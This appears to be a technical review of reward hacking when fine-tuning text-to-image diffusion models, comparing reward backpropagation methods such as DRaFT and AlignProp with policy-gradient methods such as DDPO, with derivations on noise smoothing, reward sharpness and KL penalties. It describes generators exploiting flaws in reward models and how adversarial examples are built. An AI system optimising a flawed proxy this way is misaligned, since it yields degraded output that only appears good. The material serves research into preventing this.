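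The number of reward queries is a fairly good measure of how much computation each method uses. For each picture, DDPO and full-chain DRaFT with checkpointing both make 50 forward passes through the network to sample, 50 more forward passes, and 50 backward passes. DDPO uses the second set of forward passes to recompute the probability of each step, while DRaFT uses it to recompute the values it discarded. The two methods therefore need about the same computation per picture, except that DRaFT also needs a backward pass through the decoder and the reward model. DRaFT-1 makes only 50 forward passes and one backward pass, about a third of the total.

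### DRaFT against DDPO

Clark and colleagues claim that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the algorithms of Black and colleagues. They don't give a unit for this speedup or say which of two DDPO runs they compared against. The original run had a bug in its aesthetic reward. Kevin Black, DDPO's first author, reran the experiment for them, and the new run reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Their chart comparing the methods uses the corrected run, so the 200-fold claim probably does too. They don't describe the bug, so it is unclear whether it made DDPO look better or worse than it is.

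The run sizes help identify what the 200 counts. For the 45 animal prompts, Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT with four pictures per update for 2,000 updates, or 8,000 pictures. This took about 1.5 hours on four of Google's TPUv4 machine-learning chips. If the 200 counts reward queries, DRaFT reached 7.4 within 250 pictures, which is about 62 updates, or roughly three minutes at the run's average pace.

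The 200-fold speedup almost certainly refers to reward queries, which the chart also measures. DDPO's usual recipe makes four gradient updates for every 256 pictures, so 50,000 reward queries correspond to about 780 updates. If the speedup referred to gradient updates, DRaFT would have raised the score from below 6 to 7.4 in only about four updates, which is much harder to believe. The speedup probably describes DRaFT-LV, the fastest variant. DRaFT-LV scores each picture and its two re-noised copies, so if the copies also count as queries, 250 queries would come from only about 83 pictures.

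Some of this gap may come from DDPO's settings. Its very tight clipping limits how much each batch of images can change the model, and nobody in this comparison searched for the fastest DDPO settings that still train stably. Because the figure compares two published recipes, the part of the gap due to the gradient estimator alone could be smaller.

### AlignProp against DDPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both methods on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size. DDPO's official code expects eight GPUs, so they accumulated gradients over several smaller batches to compensate. With HPSv2 as the reward, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. They call this a 25-fold speed-up, although the two times give a ratio of about 29. They also report that AlignProp needs 25 times less data, so it reduces the number of images and the training time by similar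 factors, as the pass counts would suggest.

A score of 2.8 is a low target, however. (These HPSv2 scores are on a scale ten times the one Clark and colleagues use.) Untuned Stable Diffusion already scores 2.74 on the training prompts, so the comparison covers a rise of 0.06, about a tenth of AlignProp's eventual gain. The ratio would be different for another target, and for a target of 3.0 there would be no DDPO time to compare, because DDPO finished at 2.87.

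The final scores show a wider gap. RWR in this table is the reward-weighted regression that DDPO was meant to improve on:

| Method | Aesthetic score, training animals | HPSv2, training prompts | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.73 | 2.74 | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| RWR | 6.21 | 2.81 | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 2.87 | 6.82 | 2.93 |
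| AlignProp | 8.94 | 3.30 | 8.71 | 3.32 |

On the training animals, AlignProp gained 3.21 points over the untuned model and DDPO gained 1.45. On HPSv2's training prompts, AlignProp's gain was about four times DDPO's. Most of these gains carry over to new prompts, so the generator didn't just memorise good pictures for the prompts it saw. But the new prompts don't test for reward hacking, because the generator trained on the same reward model that scores them, and a trick that fools HPSv2 could work on any prompt.

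The aesthetic score of 8.94 is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives two conflicting training lengths. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the results in the table as coming from 100 epochs of training, but they write in the appendix that they stopped training on the aesthetic reward at the seventh epoch, because pictures stop matching their prompts when the score goes too high. In a separate experiment, where they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned generators, the one trained on the aesthetic reward scored only 7.13. It is unclear from the paper whether this was the version they stopped early. If it was, the AlignProp model they considered safe from over-optimization scored about the same as DDPO, and the 8.94 comes from a model trained past the safe point.

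### How high a policy gradient can go

DDPO had scored 7.18 and 7.4 when two groups stopped measuring, but it scores higher in longer runs. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to consistency models, which generate images in only a few steps. To compare fairly with DDPO, its main experiments used the same number of reward queries as Black and colleagues, which was too few for the scores to level off. In the longer runs on the aesthetic predictor, DDPO reached about 9.5 after 72 hours, above AlignProp's 8.94, and then training crashed. The paper's own method reached roughly 10, the highest rating in the predictor's training data.

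So a policy gradient can reach very high scores if it runs for long enough. The table above therefore mostly shows how far each method got in a limited time. It doesn't show that a policy gradient would stay at scores where the pictures are still good.

Policy-gradient methods have also become cheaper since 2023. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, argue that updating every denoising step wastes computation. Early in the chain the picture has no stable structure, so its final score says little about whether a particular step was good. Late in the chain the score has stopped improving, and further training there mostly overfits small details. Their add-on, AdaScope, starts updating at the step where the predicted image's match to the prompt settles down, and stops at the step where the reward does. (When they write of "backpropagating the final reward" to all denoising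 steps, they mean giving each step the same score, as DDPO does. They don't mean differentiating the reward model.)

They report in their abstract that this cuts computation by 59%, but write in the introduction that it reduces computation *to* 59%, which would be a 41% cut. If a saving of either size applied to DDPO in Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison, a 25-fold gap would shrink to about 10-fold or 15-fold. Backpropagation would still be well ahead, and it also has more efficient variants, such as DRaFT-LV.

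### Collapse under backpropagation

DRaFT's animal pictures improved early and then collapsed, but Clark and colleagues don't say at which update the collapse began. These runs lasted 2,000 updates, so it presumably happened within 8,000 pictures. Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to "the methods" when discussing a chart that also includes ReFL and DDPO. They received DDPO's results from Black instead of running it, so the remark presumably covers only the backpropagation methods.

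They tried two ways of keeping the pictures varied. The first was dropout in the aesthetic predictor, randomly switching off part of the network each time it scores a picture, so that a trick that depends on a few particular features of the predictor should work less reliably. The generator still collapsed, even with a dropout rate of 95%. Second, they paired up the pictures in each batch and gave the generator extra reward if the two pictures in a pair looked different. They measured the difference with plain pixel distance and with LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look to people. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the pictures in a batch more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised. They were not satisfied with the results from either measure.

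DRaFT damaged pictures with other rewards too. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt as the reward, the CLIP score rose but the pictures got worse after many updates. In another experiment, the reward was higher for pictures that JPEG compresses badly. With too much training, these pictures filled up with fine texture and lost their subject, and one octopus had more than eight arms. JPEG compression is a fixed formula, so the generator was producing the noise that this reward favours, not exploiting flaws in a trained network.

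AlignProp's first version collapsed even faster. When Prabhudesai and colleagues passed the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps every time, the generator made the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They used the random truncation length to prevent this. They report the time to collapse in epochs, not images, so it can't be compared directly with DDPO's reward queries.

They also compared pictures from several methods after 2, 8 and 14 gradient updates. They judged that ReFL was already over-optimizing by update 14. DDPO's pictures had changed little from the untuned model's by then. This is the closest either paper comes to testing which method hacks the reward first, and it mostly shows the weakness of comparing methods after equal numbers of updates. DDPO's pictures were undamaged because DDPO had barely begun to raise the score.

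Prabhudesai and colleagues list over-optimization as AlignProp's only limitation. They present it as a drawback of relying on a differentiable reward, but the condition they give is an imperfect reward function, and a policy gradient trained on the same reward model would meet it too. They don't regard AlignProp's higher scores as mere hacking, since people in their study preferred its pictures to DDPO's.

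### When hacking begins under a policy gradient

The reports on policy gradients are even less precise about when the damage starts. The natural comparison for DRaFT's run is DDPO's corrected run, which used the same reward and animal prompts. Clark and colleagues give its score but don't say specifically whether DDPO's images had begun to look alike.

Neither that run's 50,000 reward queries nor DRaFT's 8,000 pictures marks when reward hacking began, so the roughly sixfold difference between them doesn't measure how much sooner backpropagation hacks the reward. DDPO may or may not have been hacking the reward by 50,000 queries, and DRaFT's collapse could have begun much earlier than the end of its 8,000-picture run.

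Two reports describe policy-gradient runs that broke down, but they may have failed in a different way. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* follows a DDPO run that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore until what the paper calls reward collapse. The run was still giving its best results at 1,200 and 1,400 training steps. "Reward collapse" there most likely means that the score itself dropped, not that the pictures lost their variety.

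The crash at 9.5 in *RL for Consistency Models* looks similar. DDPO crashed in the same way when the reward was how well a picture matched its prompt. The suspected cause is DDPO's fixed learning rate, and reducing the rate gradually might prevent the crash. That would make it an optimisation failure in which, unlike in reward hacking, the score fell. The pictures DDPO made at 9.5, just before it crashed, would be more informative. DRaFT's and AlignProp's generators might well have collapsed at that score, and if DDPO's had too, how fast the score rose would matter much less than how high it got.

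Neither Clark and colleagues nor Prabhudesai and colleagues report when hacking begins for both backpropagation and policy-gradient fine-tuning. They show that backpropagation raises the score faster and can ruin a generator within a short run, but they didn't run DDPO, a policy-gradient method, long enough to see when it would do the same. Their measurements date from 2023 and come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

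The speed ratio could be quite different for larger diffusion models and for flow models, which are closely related and used in many newer image generators. Some of these generators need far fewer steps per picture. Having fewer steps reduces the compute needed for full backpropagation and makes its gradients less likely to explode, but it also reduces the compute a policy gradient needs per picture, so it isn't obvious which method would benefit more.

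## The view that the reward gradient itself leads to the reward model's flaws

If the reward gradient itself leads the generator to the reward model's errors, direct backpropagation would damage images for a reason other than its speed. Kim and Sim (2026) state the strongest form of this view in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, where they treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack.

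### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but that makes a neural network give a very different answer. An attacker who has the network's weights can easily make one by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels and shifting every pixel a little in the direction the gradient indicates.

This works because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose that close to a given picture the network's output changes like $w \cdot x$, where $x$ lists the $d$ pixel values and $w$ is the gradient. If the attacker shifts each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, the effects add up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When the entries of $w$ follow a bell curve,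 the first total is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ times the second. A 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, so a faint change chosen using the gradient moves the output about 700 times as far as an equally faint random change.

An attacker who can only query the network for scores has to estimate the gradient from them. Nudging one value at a time would take 786,432 extra queries to estimate the gradient that a single backward pass computes. Practical score-only attacks nudge all the pixels at random and average the results, which takes far fewer queries but still many more than one. A policy gradient estimates its update in much the same way.

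This comparison is only an analogy. An attacker can change the pixels of one picture freely, while fine-tuning changes weights that have to produce every picture and may be unable to produce the required pattern of pixels. A successful attack also leaves the picture looking the same, whereas reward hacking usually damages it visibly. Score-only attacks also succeed with enough queries, so the analogy explains well why backpropagation would reach a flaw sooner but gives less reason to think that a policy gradient would miss it altogether.

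Kim and Sim also point to earlier work on classifier guidance, which steers a diffusion model's sampling with a classifier's gradient. Ordinary classifiers made the pictures worse, and classifiers with adversarial training (training on inputs altered by an attacker) did less harm. This evidence is closer to the case of reward models because it links bad pictures to the quality of the gradient. Kim and Sim consider adversarial training impractical for a reward model, which would need to be much larger and have more human labels.

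### DRaFT against an image classifier

Clark and colleagues made adversarial examples with DRaFT itself. They used a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, as the reward model. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, but the reward was the log of the classifier's probability for "cat". The generator could raise its reward only by making pictures that followed the prompt badly or that fooled the classifier.

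The fine-tuned generator mostly kept the animals' shapes, so a person would still see a mouse, but gave them cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues think this reflects a bias that other researchers had already found in classifiers of this type, which rely more on texture than on shape. They show example pictures but give no success rate.

The experiment shows that the reward gradient can lead a generator to a specific weakness of the network that scores its pictures, but not that only a gradient could do so. Cat-like fur is a visible feature that can vary in amount. If some mice come out slightly furrier than others, the classifier will presumably score them slightly higher, and a policy gradient can learn from that difference. An ordinary adversarial pattern is harder to find by chance, because it raises the classifier's score only when thousands of pixels change in a coordinated way.

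### Noise from ImageReward's gradient

*Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes damage that looks more like a classic adversarial pattern. The team compressed Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a faster generator that needs only two to four steps. During training, this generator repeatedly turns a noisy latent into a finished one in a single run of the network. Li and colleagues decoded the result, scored it, and added the reward gradient to the usual training signal.

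With ImageReward as the reward, the pictures filled with high-frequency noise, a fine grain unrelated to the subject. The gradient passed back through only one run of the generator, so a long denoising chain can't be the cause. ImageReward had done better than HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor in Hong and colleagues' test with damaged pictures, so a reward model can be fairly good at ranking finished pictures and still have a gradient that leads to noise.

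Li and colleagues removed the noise by putting a second, smaller reward model between the generator and ImageReward. This proxy works on latents instead of pixels. In each training iteration it learns from three latents:

1. the latent of a real picture,
2. the fast generator's own output,
3. the output of a slowly updated copy of the generator.

Training adjusts the proxy to match ImageReward's preference within each pair of latents. The generator then follows the proxy's gradient and never receives ImageReward's. The grain disappeared in the examples Li and colleagues show. They also report that the method improved on the fast generator without reward guidance, in both realism and HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2.

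The generator still followed a reward gradient after this change, so reward gradients in general can't be the problem. The proxy learned from ImageReward's scores and not its gradient, so it could copy the broad ranking of pictures without the small irregularities that gave the grain high scores. This is good evidence that ImageReward's own gradient was partly responsible. Another possible explanation is that the proxy keeps learning from the generator's latest output, so it can correct a flaw as the generator starts to exploit it. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy gradient on ImageReward, so the experiment can't show whether one would have avoided the noise.

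### The smoothing argument

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, explain why a policy gradient might avoid the reward model's flaws. Their method also trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one, but it uses a policy gradient, and the reward measures the similarity of the two generators' pictures using pretrained image encoders. They give four reasons for not backpropagating through those encoders, one of which is reward hacking. Backpropagation follows the encoder's gradient exactly in every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture. A policy gradient never computes that gradient and follows it only on average, after the sampling noise has smoothed it. It also clips each update. They add that policy gradients can still hack the reward.

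A reward of one variable shows what the smoothing does:

$$r(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x).$$

Suppose that people's liking for a picture rises steadily with $x$. The first term is then the part that the reward model gets right, and the sine is a ripple that it has added by mistake. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, but it dominates the slope:

$$r'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x).$$

The trend contributes a slope of 1, and the ripple contributes anything from −5 to 5. A method that follows $r'$ in small steps climbs to the nearest crest and stops there. Averaged over random starting points, the climb raises the score by about 0.11, and less than 0.01 of that comes from the trend. A real picture could have thousands of directions with similar ripples, and climbing all of them would raise the score a lot and fill the picture with meaningless detail.

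Now add Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to $x$ before scoring, and average over the noise. With $\omega = 50$ and $z$ a standard random draw, the average of the ripple is

$$0.1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sin(\omega x + \omega\sigma z)\right] = 0.1\sin(\omega x)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\omega\sigma z)\right],$$

because the other term in the expansion of the sine is as often positive as negative and averages to zero. To find the remaining average, write $g(k) = \mathbb{E}[\cos(kz)]$ and differentiate. Integration by parts against the Gaussian density gives

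$$g'(k) = -\mathbb{E}\left[z\sin(kz)\right] = -k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(kz)\right] = -k\,g(k).$$

Since $g(0) = 1$, the solution is $g(k) = e^{-k^2/2}$. The smoothed reward is therefore

$$\bar r(x) = x + 0.1\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\sin(50x).$$

The noise leaves the trend alone and shrinks the ripple, by an amount that depends very strongly on $\sigma$:

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Factor on the ripple | Largest slope of the ripple | Slope of the trend |
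|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 1 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the ripple has practically gone, and a method that climbs the smoothed reward would follow the trend. At $\sigma = 0.02$ the ripple is still three times as steep as the trend. The slopes are equal at about $\sigma = 0.036$, a little over a quarter of the ripple's wavelength. Noise therefore protects mainly against flaws that are narrow compared with the noise.

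### Which methods the noise protects

The sampler produces this smoothing, so it isn't an advantage specific to the policy gradient. On the same noisy chain, the pathwise gradient and the policy gradient have the same average, which here is the slope of $\bar r$. A single pathwise estimate does contain the full ripple, as Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue. In the example at $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 1 plus a ripple term with a standard deviation of about 3.5. But that term is positive in some samples and negative in others, and its average over 256 pictures has a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The ripple makes the pathwise estimate noisier but doesn't bias it toward a crest.

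In practice, though, direct backpropagation usually runs on DDIM, the $\sigma = 0$ row of the table. The starting noise still varies from picture to picture, but it offers much less protection, because the network takes each latent as input and can learn to move each picture to its own nearest crest of the reward. The published versions of DRaFT and AlignProp therefore lack a protection that DDPO always has. Tighkhorshid and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their comparison of the two approaches, where the backpropagation runs use a deterministic chain and a truncated backward pass.

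If the missing noise were the main problem, backpropagating through a noisy sampler should help. Using a noisy sampler made little difference with DRaFT, but Clark and colleagues don't say whether that was also true of the collapse, so this is only weak evidence against the smoothing argument.

The noise is also smallest in the last steps, where it would matter most because fine texture, such as the grain that Li and colleagues saw, takes its final form there. The fresh noise in a step is part of the total noise that the latent should hold after that step, so $s_t$ can't be larger than $\sigma_{t-1}$, which falls to almost nothing by the end of the chain. Earlier steps add much more noise, but the network runs again after each of them and can adjust to the noise. The last steps are closer to the second row of the table than to the last row, so a policy gradient would on average follow the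 ripple there too, only more slowly.

How slowly this happens depends on the size of the ripples in a real reward model, relative to the noise in the latent. Tighkhorshid and colleagues don't measure this, and the numbers in the example are only illustrative. The smoothing argument also doesn't cover broad flaws, such as the classifier's bias toward cat-like texture, which no realistic amount of sampling noise would average away.

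Tighkhorshid and colleagues didn't rely on clipping alone either, and added a KL penalty in some of their runs.

One of their results even suggests the opposite. An encoder that turns 786,432 pixel values into about 1,000 numbers can't respond to every change in the picture. They prove that the number of independent blind directions, along which a small change leaves the reward the same, is at least the difference between those two numbers, here more than 785,000. The reward gradient is at right angles to all of these directions, so it never points toward a change that the encoder misses. The random part of a policy-gradient estimate can move the picture along them, and the reward doesn't correct this drift. In a real generator the difference is less clear, because any change to shared weights moves pictures along both blind and non-blind directions. Still, a reward model can fail by rewarding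 something worthless or by ignoring something that matters, and the reward gradient points only toward the first kind of flaw.

### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim tried to measure the kind of flaw that the ripple stands for. Their hypothesis is that a reward model agrees best with people where its score changes gently from one picture to its neighbours, and that sharp regions of the score are where it goes wrong. They define reward sharpness as how far the score falls under the worst small change to the image:

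$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the change. Finding the true minimum would take a search, so they take one step of length $\rho$ straight down the gradient and use the score there. For a small step, the drop is about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. $S_1$ therefore mostly measures how steep the score is at the picture. It doesn't separate a steep false slope from a steep honest one.

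To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. During training they tracked the reward's sharpness, $S_1$, along with PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so both models tended to score the images lower when the reward was sharper.

These correlations are strong, but they were measured over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. Long training could raise sharpness and lower PickScore without one causing the other. Kim and Sim's choice of measure is also a problem. They explain in a footnote that they prefer the single downhill step because it correlated best with agreement between reward models. A search with several steps would come closer to the true worst case, so if sharpness in their sense caused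 hacking, that more accurate measure should correlate at least as well.

### Training on a flattened reward

Their remedy, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model as it is and changes the point at which training takes the gradient. Each update works as follows:

1. Generate a picture, score it, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the picture.
2. Shift the picture by $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
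3. Nudge the generator's weights by $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
4. Compute the reward gradient with the nudged weights and the shifted picture, and apply it to the original weights.

In effect, the generator climbs the lowest score in the neighbourhood instead of the score itself. The ripple example shows why this could help. If $\rho$ is at least 0.063, the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain a whole ripple, so the lowest score inside it never falls as $x$ increases, and the false crests disappear. A narrower neighbourhood leaves them in place. Like smoothing with noise, flattening removes only flaws that are small compared with the width of the neighbourhood.

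Kim and Sim set both sizes to 0.01. Taken literally, the formula spreads that length over the whole picture, changing each pixel value by an average of about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hundreds of times smaller than one step of an 8-bit image. Such a small shift could avoid only an extremely narrow flaw, so either their code scales the change differently or the benefit has another source. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, making $\rho$ ten times larger or smaller changed the final scores only slightly.

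They added RSA-FT to four backpropagation methods: DRaFT-LV, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, a later method that passes the gradient through a few evenly spaced steps. All of them trained on HPSv2. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two sets of test prompts, DrawBench and HPSv2's own:

| Method | DrawBench: HPSv2.1 | DrawBench: PickScore | DrawBench: ImageReward | HPSv2 prompts: HPSv2.1 | HPSv2 prompts: PickScore | HPSv2 prompts: ImageReward |
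|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV + RSA-FT | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp + RSA-FT | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
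| ReFL + RSA-FT | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 or 0.932 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune + RSA-FT | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 | 35.57 | 21.92 | 1.452 or 0.903 |

Two cells have two values because the paper gives different numbers in different places. For DRTune, 0.903 matches the text, so 1.452 is probably a mistake. Some of the printed gains are also wrong. In the Stable Diffusion 3 results, the HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gains repeat those for SDXL, another large generator, so a rise from 29.45 to 29.81 is labeled +0.86 instead of +0.36.

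RSA-FT raised every score in the table, a good result for a method that only changes where training takes the gradient. It is less clear that it stopped reward hacking. Kim and Sim write that without RSA-FT, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 and lowered the other two scores. But compared with the untuned model, PickScore fell in three of the four cases, by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.34, and rose in the fourth, while ImageReward rose in all four. This is mild hacking at most, and the two cross-reward checks give conflicting evidence about whether it happened.

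The HPSv2.1 scores are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the sharp gradient raises the score by exploiting flaws, a generator that avoids the flaws should gain less on the reward it trains on and more on the others. RSA-FT raised all three scores, and it added 7 points of HPSv2.1 to AlignProp on HPSv2's prompts, where AlignProp alone had gained only 1.4. That looks more like a fix for poor optimisation than a restraint on reward hacking. ReFL's results support this reading. ReFL without RSA-FT also follows the reward gradient, yet it scored much higher on all three reward models than DRaFT-LV and AlignProp did, with no sign of the trade-off that the theory predicts.

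Some of the baselines may have trained too little. In Clark and colleagues' own experiments on HPSv2, DRaFT-LV scored 0.3536 and ReFL 0.3427, but in Kim and Sim's comparison DRaFT-LV finished far behind ReFL. Kim and Sim trained DRaFT-LV for 2,500 updates with a learning rate of 0.00002 and LoRA matrices of rank 4, while Clark and colleagues used 10,000 updates, a learning rate ten times higher and rank 32.

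Kim and Sim also tested the two parts of RSA-FT separately. For AlignProp, shifting only the picture raised HPSv2.1 from 25.12 to 30.98, and nudging only the weights raised it to 31.56. (The main table has 24.93 for the same baseline.) Nudging the weights is based on a technique that often improves neural network training, so its success is weak evidence of flaws in how the reward model scores images. For DRTune, either part alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83, although Kim and Sim write that each part improved every score.

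The effect was smaller on larger generators. On SDXL, ReFL and DRTune raised PickScore without any remedy, and RSA-FT added between 0.9 and 1.5 points of HPSv2.1. On Stable Diffusion 3, both methods lowered PickScore by 0.03 to 0.07, and RSA-FT raised it above the untuned model's level. These figures fit the theory best, but the differences are tiny and the tables have no error bars. On Flux.1-dev, all three scores rose with or without the remedy.

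RSA-FT might also work by keeping the generator closer to its starting point. Kim and Sim measured the distance between the tuned and untuned generators' pictures using FID. Adding RSA-FT to ReFL cut this distance from 76 to 49, but adding it to DRTune raised it from 89 to 93, so staying close can't explain the gains in general.

All of these scores come from reward models, so Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures with and without RSA-FT. They count the result as support for RSA-FT but say the study is too small for firm conclusions. The study also covers only backpropagation methods, so a preference for the RSA-FT pictures would show that flattening helps DRaFT or ReFL, but not whether DDPO's pictures are better than either at the same score.

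Kim and Sim tested no policy-gradient method and leave that to future work. Their sharpness measure would suit the comparison well. If the reward gradient leads to sharp, unreliable regions of the score and a policy gradient does not, DRaFT's pictures should have a higher $S_1$ than DDPO's with the same HPSv2 score.

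## The view that any method given a flawed reward ends in the same place

If a flawed reward model leads every optimiser to the same bad pictures, direct backpropagation differs from a policy gradient only in reaching them sooner. The argument for this view starts from the training objective, and it also requires evidence that policy gradients hack their rewards when run long enough.

### The best generator when nothing holds it back

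Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that reward hacking is inevitable under the usual objective. They suppose that the generator could produce any distribution $p$ of pictures at all, and ask which one earns the highest average reward. For a prompt $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[r(c,x)\right] = \int p(x)\, r(c,x)\, dx \;\le\; \max_x\, r(c,x).$$

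A generator's expected reward equals the maximum reward only if all its probability is on pictures with the top score, so the best generator makes either a single picture or any mixture of pictures that tie for that score. The proof makes no assumption about the training method, so it applies to both DRaFT and DDPO.

This view also explains why dropout in the aesthetic predictor didn't prevent DRaFT from collapsing. Dropout varies the score a picture gets, but training responds to the average score, which is itself a fixed reward function with its own top-scoring picture. Even 95% dropout could only change which picture scores highest.

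Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean collapse. They argue that it comes from maximising expected reward, and that better reward models wouldn't remove it. They contrast their proof with a passage by Clark and colleagues, who treat reward hacking as a sign of defects in the reward and see finding those defects efficiently as a crucial step toward fixing them. On that view, fast hacking would be useful because it would quickly reveal that a reward model needs work.

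The two positions concern different kinds of damage. Even a perfect reward model would score one picture highest for each prompt, so the generator would still lose its variety, but that picture would be good. Extra limbs and garish colours appear only if the reward model scores them above sound pictures, and the proof doesn't show that any reward model does. The sameness therefore comes from the objective and the ugliness from the reward model, whichever optimiser is used. DRaFT's usefulness for finding flaws does depend on the optimiser, because a developer who plans to train with a policy gradient needs to know which flaws a policy gradient would find.

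### The best generator under a KL penalty

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the answer. Written out for one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[r - \beta \log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each picture's pretrained probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\; e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

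where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the best generator. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for whole denoising chains. The reward depends only on the finished picture, so summing over all the chains that end in the same picture gives the formula above.

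Suppose the pretrained generator makes a certain flawed picture once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model gives it 8 while all the ordinary pictures get 6. The odds of the flawed picture are then $0.001/0.999$ multiplied by $e^{2/\beta}$:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor $e^{2/\beta}$ | Flawed picture's share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
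| 0.29 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.2 | about 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.1 | about 485 million | over 99.99% |

As $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the flawed picture goes from appearing occasionally to making up nearly all of the generator's output. If its pretrained probability were one in a billion, its share at $\beta = 0.2$ would be only about 0.002%. The penalty therefore works best against pictures that the pretrained generator almost never makes.

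He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the formula to a pair of pictures:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the pretrained generator is equally likely to make two pictures, the tuned generator will favor the one with the higher reward, even when it is the worse picture. The penalty also holds back good pictures that the pretrained generator rarely makes, because nothing in the formula distinguishes a rare good picture from a rare flawed one.

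### The route and the stopping point

Both results describe where training would eventually end, but developers stop before then. The generator they release depends on how it changes during training and when they stop, and the theorems don't address either.

An idealised optimiser shows what the view would need. Let it raise the log-probability of each picture at a rate equal to the gap between that picture's reward and the current average, with no penalty:

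$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log p_\tau(x) = r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\tau}[r].$$

The average is the same for every picture, so after training for a time $\tau$ the distribution is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tau r(x)}$. This is the penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/\tau$. In the example, the flawed picture would have 0.7% of the samples at $\tau = 1$ and 96% at $\tau = 5$. Stopping early would produce the same generators as adding a KL penalty, and a faster optimiser would differ from a slower one only in when it reached each row of the table.

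This route also stays as close as possible to the pretrained generator for each average reward it reaches. A distribution with the same average reward as $p^*$ and a smaller KL divergence would score higher on the penalised objective, which $p^*$ already maximises. A method that reaches the same reward by another route must therefore move the generator at least as far, and may damage it more.

Like the idealised optimiser, policy gradients make pictures more or less likely, but they can only reinforce pictures they have sampled. A batch of 256 would have only a 23% chance of containing the flawed picture from the example. If the pretrained probability were one in a million, a run of 50,000 pictures would have about a 5% chance of producing it, unless training had already made it more likely. Direct backpropagation shifts every picture towards higher reward without having to sample the flawed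 one first, and could arrive at a picture that the pretrained generator would never have made.

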